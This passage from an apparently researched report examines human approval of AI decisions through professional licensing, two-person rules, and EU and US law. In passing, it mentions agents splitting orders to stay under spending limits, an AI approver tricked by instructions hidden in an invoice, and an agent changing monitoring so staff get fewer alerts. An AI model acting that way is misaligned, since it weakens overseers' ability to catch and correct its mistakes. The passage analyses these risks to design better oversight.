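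Much of the recent guidance also concerns process. Matera expects courts to look for minutes that record real discussion, regular performance reviews and documented validation. Galeote Muñoz (2025), in *Los administradores y su toma de decisiones*, finds no Spanish or EU rule specifically on AI in the boardroom, and proposes a decision protocol and a chief AI officer. These measures could help, since a review might catch an agent that counts contracts twice. But an AI agent can also draft the minutes, the directors' questions and the validation report at almost no cost, so a judge reading the file years later might struggle to tell whether any director had thought about the decision.

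The duty in *Healey* is harder to satisfy through formalities alone, because each director has to understand a particular document. It works best when directors already know enough to spot the mistake, as they did at Centro. It would be less effective against a subtle flaw in a valuation model. The penalties were also mild. The court fined the former chief executive A$30,000 and banned the former finance chief from managing companies for two years, but it neither fined nor banned the non-executive directors.

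## What do licensed professions show about keeping acts for humans?

Licensed professions have kept certain acts for humans for more than a century. Their record suggests this works best when the licence holder must take part in the work, as engineers must before they seal a drawing. It works much less well when somebody else can control or replace the licence holder, a problem medicine has had for decades. Several US states now apply licensing rules to AI, but they differ widely on which acts they reserve for humans.

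### How a profession reserves an act

A statute defines the profession's scope of practice, the set of acts that belong to it. Maryland's definition of engineering, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes design, planning and the inspection of construction but excludes purely nontechnical management. The state licenses individuals who have the required training and pass an exam, and forbids everyone else to perform the acts. A licensing board can fine licence holders, suspend them or revoke their licences, which usually ends their careers. Medicine and law work the same way, except that courts usually control law licences.

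In law, whether a task requires a license often depends on whether it counts as legal advice. In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), the Florida Supreme Court let a secretary sell divorce forms and type in what her customers had written, but prohibited her from telling them which forms they needed or correcting their mistakes. A chatbot that advises a tenant about her own lease gives roughly the kind of help the court prohibited.

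Claiming to have a licence can also break the rules. In Colorado, a person who claims to be a professional engineer counts as practising engineering, under the statute in Counsel Stack. Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI in May 2026 over characters that posed as licensed doctors. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, White (2026) reported that chatbots on five other sites also claimed Pennsylvania medical licences and supplied false licence numbers when prompted. Such cases are easier for a state to argue than cases over whether a reply was medical advice, because the state can check whether a licence number is real, while the meaning of medical advice is open to dispute.

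### The engineer's seal

An engineer signs final drawings and stamps them with a personal seal. Building departments generally refuse a permit if the seal is missing, so the owner of a planned office tower cannot just bypass the engineer.

An engineer who seals a drawing certifies that she was in "responsible charge" of the work, which the model licensing law for US states defines as direct control and personal supervision. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion, and does not accept a review of drawings that someone else has already prepared as sufficient.

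States differ in how they define what a licensed engineer must do. The Alabama Administrative Code requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical policy and design. California's test is whether the engineer who signed can answer questions about the work, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. The engineer must also approve engineering decisions before anyone carries them out, according to *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 16 § 404.1*. New Mexico's definition, published in Counsel Stack, is looser, with an emphasis on a licensed engineer having critically examined the finished product.

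These differences affect whether an engineer may seal drawings made by an AI agent. Suppose an agent designs a footbridge overnight and an engineer spends the next day checking it. Under NSPE's reading she may not seal the drawings, however well she checked, because the agent made every design choice before she arrived. In New Mexico she probably could. If she had instead set the loads, chosen the type of structure and approved each main decision before the agent built on it, she could probably seal the drawings in any of these states. North Carolina's board recently made such arrangements easier. NCBELS (2024) explains that the amended rule no longer mentions employees but still requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge and control.

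Responsible charge addresses the problem of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. An engineer in responsible charge learns about the design as it develops, so she knows enough to refuse it. The drawback is that the AI agent has to wait for her.

Engineers use the term "plan stamping" for sealing work they did not supervise. *A Tough Lesson*, by the engineer-training company PDH-Pro, describes a Kentucky engineer who sealed a plan by a drafting technician outside his control. He had not heard of the project until someone asked him to sign. His licensing board fined him $5,000 and ordered him to take a 60-hour ethics course. Florida's board revoked Robert Kany's licence for sealing drawings he had neither prepared nor supervised, according to Judge Griffin's opinion on Kany's appeal.

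Licensing boards are harsher when people die. In 1981 two walkways fell in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung, which doubled the load on a connection, and the engineering firm had approved the fabricator's drawings without checking that connection. Two of the firm's engineers, Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan, lost their Missouri licences. They argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but a state appeals court upheld the discipline in 1988.

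A licensing board can rarely tell from a drawing whether the engineer supervised its preparation, so it relies heavily on complaints and accidents to discover plan stamping, the practice of sealing plans without supervising the work. The cases it sees are therefore a poor guide to how common the practice is.

### The doctor who owns the practice on paper

More than 30 US states restrict the corporate practice of medicine, meaning an ordinary company may not own a medical practice or employ doctors to treat patients. Most make exceptions, often for hospitals. The usual argument is that a company cannot hold a medical licence, and that a doctor who works for investors may put profits ahead of patients. Most states also stop non-lawyers from owning law firms, although Arizona dropped that rule in 2021.

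Investors who want to own medical practices commonly use a "friendly physician" structure:

1. A doctor owns all the shares in the practice, which employs the other doctors.
2. The practice signs a long contract with a management company, which handles the billing, premises, equipment and office staff for a fee that can absorb most of the profit.
3. The doctor agrees not to sell the shares freely, and the management company can have them transferred to another doctor of its choice, often for a token price.

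The third step does the most damage to the doctor's independence. She can refuse to cut appointments to ten minutes, but the company can then replace her with an owner who agrees. Nominee directors pose a similar problem for rules that require human officers.

Oregon's Senate Bill 951, which became law in June 2025, bars management companies and their staff from holding a majority of the shares in a medical practice they manage, or from controlling its clinical decisions, including its staffing levels and the time doctors spend with patients. The law also bans most agreements that let a manager control the transfer of shares. It covers new arrangements from 2026, but older ones have until 2029 to comply, so it is too early to know how well it works. California passed a narrower law in 2025 that bars private equity firms and hedge funds from interfering with the judgment of doctors and dentists.

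Oregon exempts telemedicine practices that have no clinic in the state. An AI-staffed practice would probably be such a practice, with one doctor owning it on paper and the AI's developer serving as the management company.

### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois was among the first states to reserve therapeutic conversations for humans. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, signed in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. That approval can become a rubber stamp more easily than a conversation can, because the therapist has to be present for the conversation. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

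Illinois's ban on AI therapy exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The ban may well not cover a general chatbot that people confide in. The Daily Herald reported that the state would rely on complaints to enforce the law, and that there were doubts over whether AI companies could comply just by adding disclaimers. At least one provider, Ash, blocked users in Illinois, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt clinical research at academic medical centers.

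Other states followed, and by November 2026 seven banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). The other six were Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

### Insurers and lawyers in California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to help process requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the patient's history and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the treatment. The law does not reserve approvals for humans. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

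SB 1120 lets insurers automate approvals but not denials. Requiring a human for denials is sensible because a wrongful denial can harm a patient's health, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. The requirement also makes denials slower and more expensive than approvals. The protection weakens if doctors sign denials in bulk, as some insurers' doctors have reportedly done.

California's SB 574, enacted on September 30, 2026, forbids lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. They may still use it, but must take reasonable steps to verify its output. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation. Arbitrators, the private judges parties choose to settle disputes, may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The bill passed both chambers unanimously, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney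 AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk*. Under California's usual timetable, it takes effect in January 2027.

The legislature weakened the bill's citation rule. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that the bill originally required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation, and that the final version dropped "read". A lawyer could now argue that she verified a case by looking it up in a database. That check would catch an invented case but not a real one that the AI had misdescribed.

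Critics in Governance Intelligence's *California State Senate bill aims to limit lawyers' use of AI* (2026) objected that the bill restated existing duties and added no way to enforce them. They have a point, since a California appeals court had already fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of invented quotations in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). The bill's rule for arbitrators probably adds more, because courts rarely reconsider the substance of an arbitrator's decision.

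### Prescriptions in Utah

By contrast, Utah has let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions since January 2026. The system covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from issuing new prescriptions, changing a treatment or renewing controlled substances. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract.

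The first phase of Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot in Utah covers 250 patients, and a licensed practitioner authorizes every renewal. Doctors will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. The pilot was still in its first phase in August, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported on its first five months. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, or 97% when cases where a second doctor sided with the AI are included. Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

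If the 97% refers to recommended renewals, about two in every hundred requests would have ended in a renewal that neither doctor supported. In the second phase, those renewals would go out before anyone reviewed them, and most would never be reviewed. That may be acceptable for low-risk drugs. The state had received no reports of serious harm by about April, and human renewals are often routine too. But the figures come from a small sample that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed, and the state has begun an independent review.

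Utah set explicit targets for a second company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. The company's AI and doctors must agree on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's early results would miss the first target if both pilots measured agreement the same way.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In April the board asked the state to suspend the program, and the state refused (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). The board and the state have since formed a working group. The federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

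In September, Utah let another company, Nolla Health, launch a pilot in which AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. For the first 100 patients, doctors approve each prescription in advance. For the next 500, they review the prescriptions daily after the AI issues them, and after that they check only a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The health law scholar Sara Gerke noted in the article that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

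Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in about nine months. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello had warned of this kind of scope creep in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, and said that courts had not yet worked out who is liable. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, which could compensate an injured patient, but if no doctor authorized the renewal, nobody's licence is clearly at risk.

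### What licensing costs and what it buys

Economists have long complained that licensing raises prices and protects people who already have licences. A White House report, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that more than a quarter of US workers needed a licence, up from under 5% in the early 1950s. It estimated that licensing raises prices by 3% to 16%, and most of the studies it reviewed found no improvement in quality.

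*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) estimates that licensing an occupation reduces the value that workers and consumers get from it by about 12%. Customers seem to value licensed workers more, which offsets about 80% of the higher prices they pay. These estimates come from occupations that some states license and others do not, so we can infer little from them about surgeons or structural engineers.

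Research on nurse practitioners bears more directly on human sign-off. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) studied states that let these nurses work without a doctor's supervision. The price of a routine child check-up fell by 3% to 16%, with no clear effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. At least for simple care, the doctor's supervision seems to have raised prices without making patients noticeably safer.

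AI could make that cost a much larger share of the total. Suppose an AI agent can handle a renewal for $2, and a doctor who earns $180 an hour spends five minutes checking it. The check, which is the reserved act, accounts for $15 of the $17 total.

The professions also help to write the rules that protect them. North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law. Illinois's licensing department says the state drew up its therapy law with its association of social workers, and the department counts protecting providers' jobs among the law's benefits (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). That is a reason to ask for evidence that patients benefit too, though it does not make the law wrong.

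The best defence of licensing is that it creates someone who can refuse an employer. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, Allan McDonald, a manager at the company that made its booster rockets, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. His superior signed instead. Under a rule like the engineer's seal, the company would have needed another licensed engineer to sign, one who had supervised the work and was willing to risk the same penalty. Most states exempt manufacturers' in-house engineers from licensing, so no such rule applied.

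The extra pay that makes licensed work expensive also gives licence holders a reason to refuse bad work, because they could lose that pay. Suppose a licence adds $20,000 a year to an engineer's income and she has 20 years left to work. Losing the licence would cost her $400,000. If the board catches one improper seal in a hundred, her expected loss from each is $4,000, which is less than a client might offer for a quick signature, say $5,000. If random audits raised the chance to one in ten, the expected loss would be $40,000. A state that wants professionals to refuse bad work may therefore do better by auditing their signatures than by making licences scarcer.

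## When does requiring two people to approve work?

A second approver helps most when the two people look at the evidence separately and have no shared reason to miss the same flaw. Four-eyes rules, which require two people to approve an action before it takes effect, are a common way to avoid relying on one person's signature. Under such a rule, a client who wanted a bad drawing sealed would have to pressure two engineers instead of one. But groups of approvers have let through serious mistakes, often because they all relied on the same faulty information.

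### Nuclear weapons, payments and bank managers

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Bases must mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability screening and know the task well enough to spot a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim clearance may not form a team. It is a violation for one person to be alone long enough to tamper, even if nothing happens.

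The Department of Defense also bars people with "Sigma 14" access from these teams. That access covers secrets about how someone might set off a weapon without authority, so someone with it could presumably do harm that a partner would not recognise. These rules apply to handling weapons, and the decision to launch them is covered by separate commitments.

Banks use maker-checker controls for payments. One employee, the maker, enters the payment, and the money does not move until another, the checker, releases it. The software does not let one person do both. The checker should compare the entry with the original instruction, such as a customer's order. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and someone who did not type the entry has a chance to catch typing errors.

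EU law applies a looser version of the two-person rule to running a bank. Under *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), supervisors may authorise a bank only if at least two persons "effectively direct" its business. The two don't have to approve each loan together, but the rule is meant to ensure that a second person at the top knows what is going on and can object. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Financial Regulation*, draft guidelines would require the same of EU branches of non-EU banks, and both people would have to be sufficiently present in the country and have enough time for the job.

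The nuclear rule mainly guards against sabotage, while maker-checker controls are also meant to catch honest mistakes. Mistakes are in one respect harder to catch, because a partner who would stop sabotage at once may miss an error that both people believe is correct.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of flaws. If a second reviewer is equally good and the two miss flaws for unrelated reasons, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of flaws will get past both, a tenth as many as would get past one reviewer.

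Now suppose both read the same AI-written summary, and that misleading statements in it cause half of each reviewer's misses. Those flaws, 5% of the total, get past both people. Each reviewer also misses another 5% for unrelated reasons, which is 5/95, or 5.26%, of the flaws that the summary does not hide. The share that both miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3%. The second reviewer now stops a little under half of the flaws that the first one missed, instead of nine-tenths.

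Adding a third reviewer would only lower the share of flaws that every reviewer misses to 5.01%, and no number of reviewers could bring it below 5% while they all read the same summary. Giving one of the original two the underlying documents instead would help far more. If she still missed 10% of flaws, but for reasons unrelated to the summary, the share that both miss would return to 1%.

### The Revlon payment

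In August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them about $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money.

The payment had gone through three people: a maker and a checker at a contractor in India, and a Citibank manager in Delaware. According to the trial court's findings, the loan software could make this interest payment only by processing it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The staff had to divert the principal to an internal account by entering that account in three separate fields, as the bank's manual said. The maker filled in only one, and the other two people agreed that this was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave anyway.

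Citibank's control was stricter than a four-eyes rule because it required three people, but all three had the same false belief about the software. A fourth person with the same belief would probably have approved the payment too. A different kind of check, such as comparing the total about to leave the bank with the interest due, would easily have caught the error.

Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the trial court let them keep it. Citibank won its appeal more than two years after the payment, as *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reported. It settled with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

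### Six warheads at Minot

In August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, and nobody involved knew it. The plane should have carried twelve cruise missiles with harmless payloads, six under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that staff at Minot had swapped one set of six for another, but the documents that crews used from day to day still listed the original set, which had its warheads in place.

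Four groups should have checked the payloads, but none did so properly: the crew that opened the storage facility, the team that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. Major General Douglas Raaberg found in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* that the bomber's navigator had checked only one missile, on the wing carrying the harmless ones.

If the four checks had been independent and each had failed one time in ten, all four would have failed together once in 10,000 shipments, but they were far from independent. According to Raaberg, the munitions squadron ignored its signed schedule and worked from informal slides prepared by a very junior airman. As a result, everyone started with the same false belief that the missiles were harmless.

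The procedures had also decayed. The Defense Science Board found that the markers for harmless missiles had shrunk from placards and orange cones to a sheet of paper. Crews hitched up the trailer while the first check, which should take about 45 minutes, was still under way. Some did not think "verify" meant physically looking. The Air Force had stopped requiring each crew to check serial numbers and sign when it took over bomber weapons.

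Tow teams had two members, which would have made sabotage harder but did not help here. At Barksdale, a crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. An airman there had looked with a flashlight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*. The crew presumably expected harmless missiles too, but it looked at the missiles themselves instead of trusting the paperwork.

### Double-checking medicines

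Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, and researchers have tested how well this works by planting errors. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, reports a trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses gave some medicines after a single check and others after each nurse had separately checked details such as the drug and dose. The order was random.

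Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with double checks. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, double checks would have caught about 89%, so adding the second nurse achieved only about half the possible improvement. Double checks helped only experienced nurses, who went from 63.2% to 82.5%, and not those with less than five years' experience. One reason was social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Double checks also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

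An earlier simulation, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), suggests that how well double-checking works depends heavily on the type of error. It randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checks. When the prescribed dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 9% of the single-check group and 33% of the double-check group noticed. When the vial was wrong, about half of the single-check group and all of the double-check group noticed. Nurses could catch the wrong vial by comparing it with the order, but catching the wrong dose took judgment because the order itself was wrong.

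A second checker can occasionally make things worse. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* defends double checks for selected medicines but mentions experienced nurses who talked junior colleagues out of acting on a suspected error.

The evidence from real wards is weaker. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors. One comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the researchers who made this comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

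Part of the explanation is that checks on real wards are seldom independent. At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses for which hospital policy required an independent double check, and only 36 got one. For more than nine doses in ten, one nurse told the other something about what to expect. The required checks had no measurable effect on errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it. Perhaps people pay more attention to checks they think are worthwhile, although the nurses may also have chosen doses that were less prone to error.

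### Face matches under the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, bars users of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

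The exemption is broad. It covers police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are probably the main users of the technology, where the rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The definition of "remote" also excludes some familiar systems. The European Commission's example is a stadium camera that checks arriving fans against a blacklist, which does not count as remote because the fans actively step in front of it.

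The requirement that two people check a match "separately" is the most useful part of the rule, but it does not guarantee that their judgments are independent. When a system searches a million faces for the closest match and gets it wrong, it tends to pick someone who looks like the suspect. Two officers who compare the same two photographs are likely to make the same mistake, especially if both can see that the system gave the match a 98% confidence score. Hiding the score would help, as would giving one officer other evidence, such as where the person was that day.

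### When both approvers rely on the same AI

These cases suggest that a second approver helps most when the two people have separate information and incentives, review few decisions, and can apply a clear standard. Relying on the same AI agent weakens some of these conditions more than others.

Of the conditions that make a second approval useful, separate information is the one that relying on AI agents weakens most. Two managers who read the same agent's report are relying on one source, and if the report is mistaken, questioning the agent may only produce more answers based on the same mistake. Using models from two developers should help somewhat, but the models were trained on much of the same text and may both read the same faulty database.

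Using AI does less to weaken the approvers' separate incentives. They can still answer to different bosses, and an embezzler who needs two signatures still needs an accomplice. But someone who can change the agent's instructions may now be able to mislead both approvers without recruiting either. A firm that relies on two signatures should therefore also require two people to approve changes to those instructions.

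Double approval is hard to sustain when there are many decisions. If an agent submits 200 decisions a day for approval and two people each spend five minutes on every one, checking takes more than 33 hours of work a day. The approvers will probably start to skim unless the firm limits double approval to a small share of decisions.

A clear standard remains useful as long as the approvers can see what it applies to. In the earlier example, where a valuation counted a contract twice, either approver could have found the error by comparing the agent's profit figure with the audited accounts. They had no similar way to check whether the acquisition was wise.

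### One human and one AI

A firm could instead pair a human approver with an AI one. This is cheaper, and the AI may catch different flaws. If the human misses 10% of flaws, the AI misses 5%, and their misses are independent, the pair will miss 0.5%, compared with 1% for two such humans. But if the AI approver is a copy of the model that wrote the proposal, it may well repeat the original mistake.

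The human checker should record her verdict before she sees the AI's, because she has less reason to look hard at something she knows the AI has approved. The nursing trial measured social loafing only between humans, and people may loaf either more or less when the other checker is an AI.

An AI approver is weaker than a human one against deliberate fraud, because it has no career to protect and a supplier might trick it with instructions hidden in an invoice. If the human approver can also change the AI's settings, one person effectively controls both approvals. A human paired with an AI would not satisfy Article 14(5), which requires two natural persons, or the Air Force's rule, which requires two certified individuals.

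The firm must also decide what happens when the human and the AI disagree. Letting the AI block anything gives it a veto over the human, but letting the human override it alone puts the firm back to one approver. A reasonable compromise is to require a second human to approve overrides. If the AI objected to 3% of 1,000 payments a day, at most 30 would need the second person's attention, though that person would have to check the invoices as well as the AI's objection.

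## Which decisions should need human approval?

Human approval matters most for decisions that could do serious damage before anyone can undo them or that would weaken people's control over the AI itself. People cannot approve everything, because a firm's agents may make thousands of decisions a day. Existing laws mostly reserve decisions that affect a person's rights, such as refusing a loan or firing a worker. Firms choose what else to reserve, often by setting a spending limit, which an agent can stay under by placing many small orders.

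### Five tests

The most familiar test is the size of the possible loss. Companies commonly let managers spend up to a fixed amount and require a superior's approval for anything more. A limit like this is easy to build into software, but it measures only the immediate payment, which can be very different from the eventual cost. For example, an agent that promises to cover a customer's future losses may cost the firm millions without spending anything when it makes the promise.

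Another test is whether the firm can reverse the decision. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) combine this test with the first in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. They say the decisions that most need authorization are those whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong. Reversibility helps only if somebody notices the mistake. Suppose an agent sets a price too low and loses the firm $2,000 an hour. Anyone could correct the price in a minute, but if nobody notices for three days, the firm loses $144,000.

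A firm's spending limits are based only on its own losses, so they don't account for harm to other people. Firing a shop assistant may cost the employer almost nothing, even if she loses the flat she rents as a result. Laws therefore tend to be based on how a decision affects someone's rights or livelihood.

Novelty is a reason to require human approval because an agent's good record is poor evidence about a kind of decision it has never made. Utah's first prescription pilot, for instance, lets AI renew prescriptions but not issue new ones. But somebody has to recognise that a case is new, and an agent that misunderstands a case may well mistake it for a familiar one. To avoid relying on the agent's judgment, firms can use markers that ordinary software can check, such as whether an order is the first from a supplier.

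The last test is whether a decision changes the AI's own powers or supervision. Raising an agent's spending limit can make its later mistakes larger, and switching off a monitor can make them harder to notice, even if neither change costs money or harms anyone that day.

Some schemes sort whole tasks by risk instead. Liu and Xu (2025) propose three tiers in *Human-controllable AI*. AI decides alone on low-risk work, such as data entry and basic customer support. On moderate-risk work, such as content moderation, AI proposes decisions and people supervise. People make the final decision on high-risk work, such as robotic surgery. These tiers are easy to apply, but a single task can include both trivial and ruinous decisions, as when data entry at Citibank led to a mistaken $900 million payment.

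### When the tests disagree

Imagine a company that rents out homes and leaves most of its management to AI agents. On one day, the agents propose five things:

| Proposal | Large sum? | Hard to reverse? | Affects someone's rights? | New kind of decision? | Changes the AI's powers or supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move $2 million between two government bond funds | Yes | No | No | No | No |
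| End a tenant's lease | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Delete old repair records | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pay $3,000 for the company's first drone inspection | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Make the monitoring software alert staff less often | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A money limit would require human approval only for the bond transfer, which is probably the safest of the five decisions. The change to the monitoring software is the hardest case. The first four tests would all let the agents make it without approval, because it would spare the staff some false alarms, the staff could reverse it in seconds, and the agents have made similar changes before. But it also determines which of the agents' other mistakes the staff hear about, and if the change was itself a mistake, they might never find out. That is a good reason to require approval for it.

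How a firm combines the tests matters as much as which ones it chooses. Suppose each of the five tests applies to 5% of an agent's decisions, independently of the others. If any one test can trigger approval, people must approve 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the decisions. With 1,000 decisions a day and five minutes for each approval, that is about 19 hours of work a day. If a decision needs approval only when all five tests apply, people will have to approve about one decision every nine years.

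A firm can save some of that work by reserving for humans only the more dangerous direction of a decision. California, for example, lets insurers automate approvals of treatment but not denials. Similarly, an agent could be free to lower its own spending limit but need a person's approval to raise it. The safer direction is not always obvious, though. Stopping an agent usually reduces risk, but not if that agent was monitoring the others.

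### Credit scores and the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses the rights test. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. Human involvement can therefore come after the decision, and only if the person asks for it.

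The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because a firm could let software reach the decision and have an employee formally approve it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed one version of this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. When she asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

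The court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Because the lender drew "strongly" on the score, the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

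If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could not have got a proper explanation from anyone. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it had not made. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had the formal authority to lend, but the court treated the score, which settled nearly every refusal, as a decision in itself.

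The court set no figure for how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, so a bank that overrules the score in a third of cases might fall outside it. The court also stressed that the case involved three parties, and it did not decide what happens when a bank's own employee approves the recommendation of the bank's own software. The answer there depends largely on whether the employee exercises any judgment.

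The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. The European Commission has proposed rewriting the article as part of its "Digital Omnibus" package of changes to EU digital law. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the package on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had no position a few days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), so the existing Article 22 remained in force.

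### The EU AI Act's high-risk list

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk. They fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit, some insurance and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and it requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to competent people. It does not require a human to approve every decision, except that two people must confirm a face match before the organisation acts on it.

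Some systems within the eight areas are exempt from the rules, for example because they only prepare material for a human's assessment. SCHUFA made a similar argument about its scores and lost. The Act also limits this exemption by treating a listed system as high-risk whenever it profiles people. Credit scoring is on the list, so a score like SCHUFA's will probably have to meet the new rules as well as Article 22.

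Like the face-match rule, these rules will not apply until December 2, 2027, because an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products follow on August 2, 2028. The delay came partly because European standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to comply. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

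Annex III focuses on the rights and safety of people outside the firm. It would probably cover the rental company's agents if they gave prospective tenants credit scores, but it would not cover the bond transfer. As written, it also does not single out a decision to weaken the agents' monitoring.

### Firing and discipline in California

California has taken a narrower approach, regulating how employers fire and discipline workers. The first attempt was SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses" bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2025, calling its restrictions "overly broad", the National Law Review reported. He objected particularly to requiring businesses to give notice of "even the most innocuous tools".

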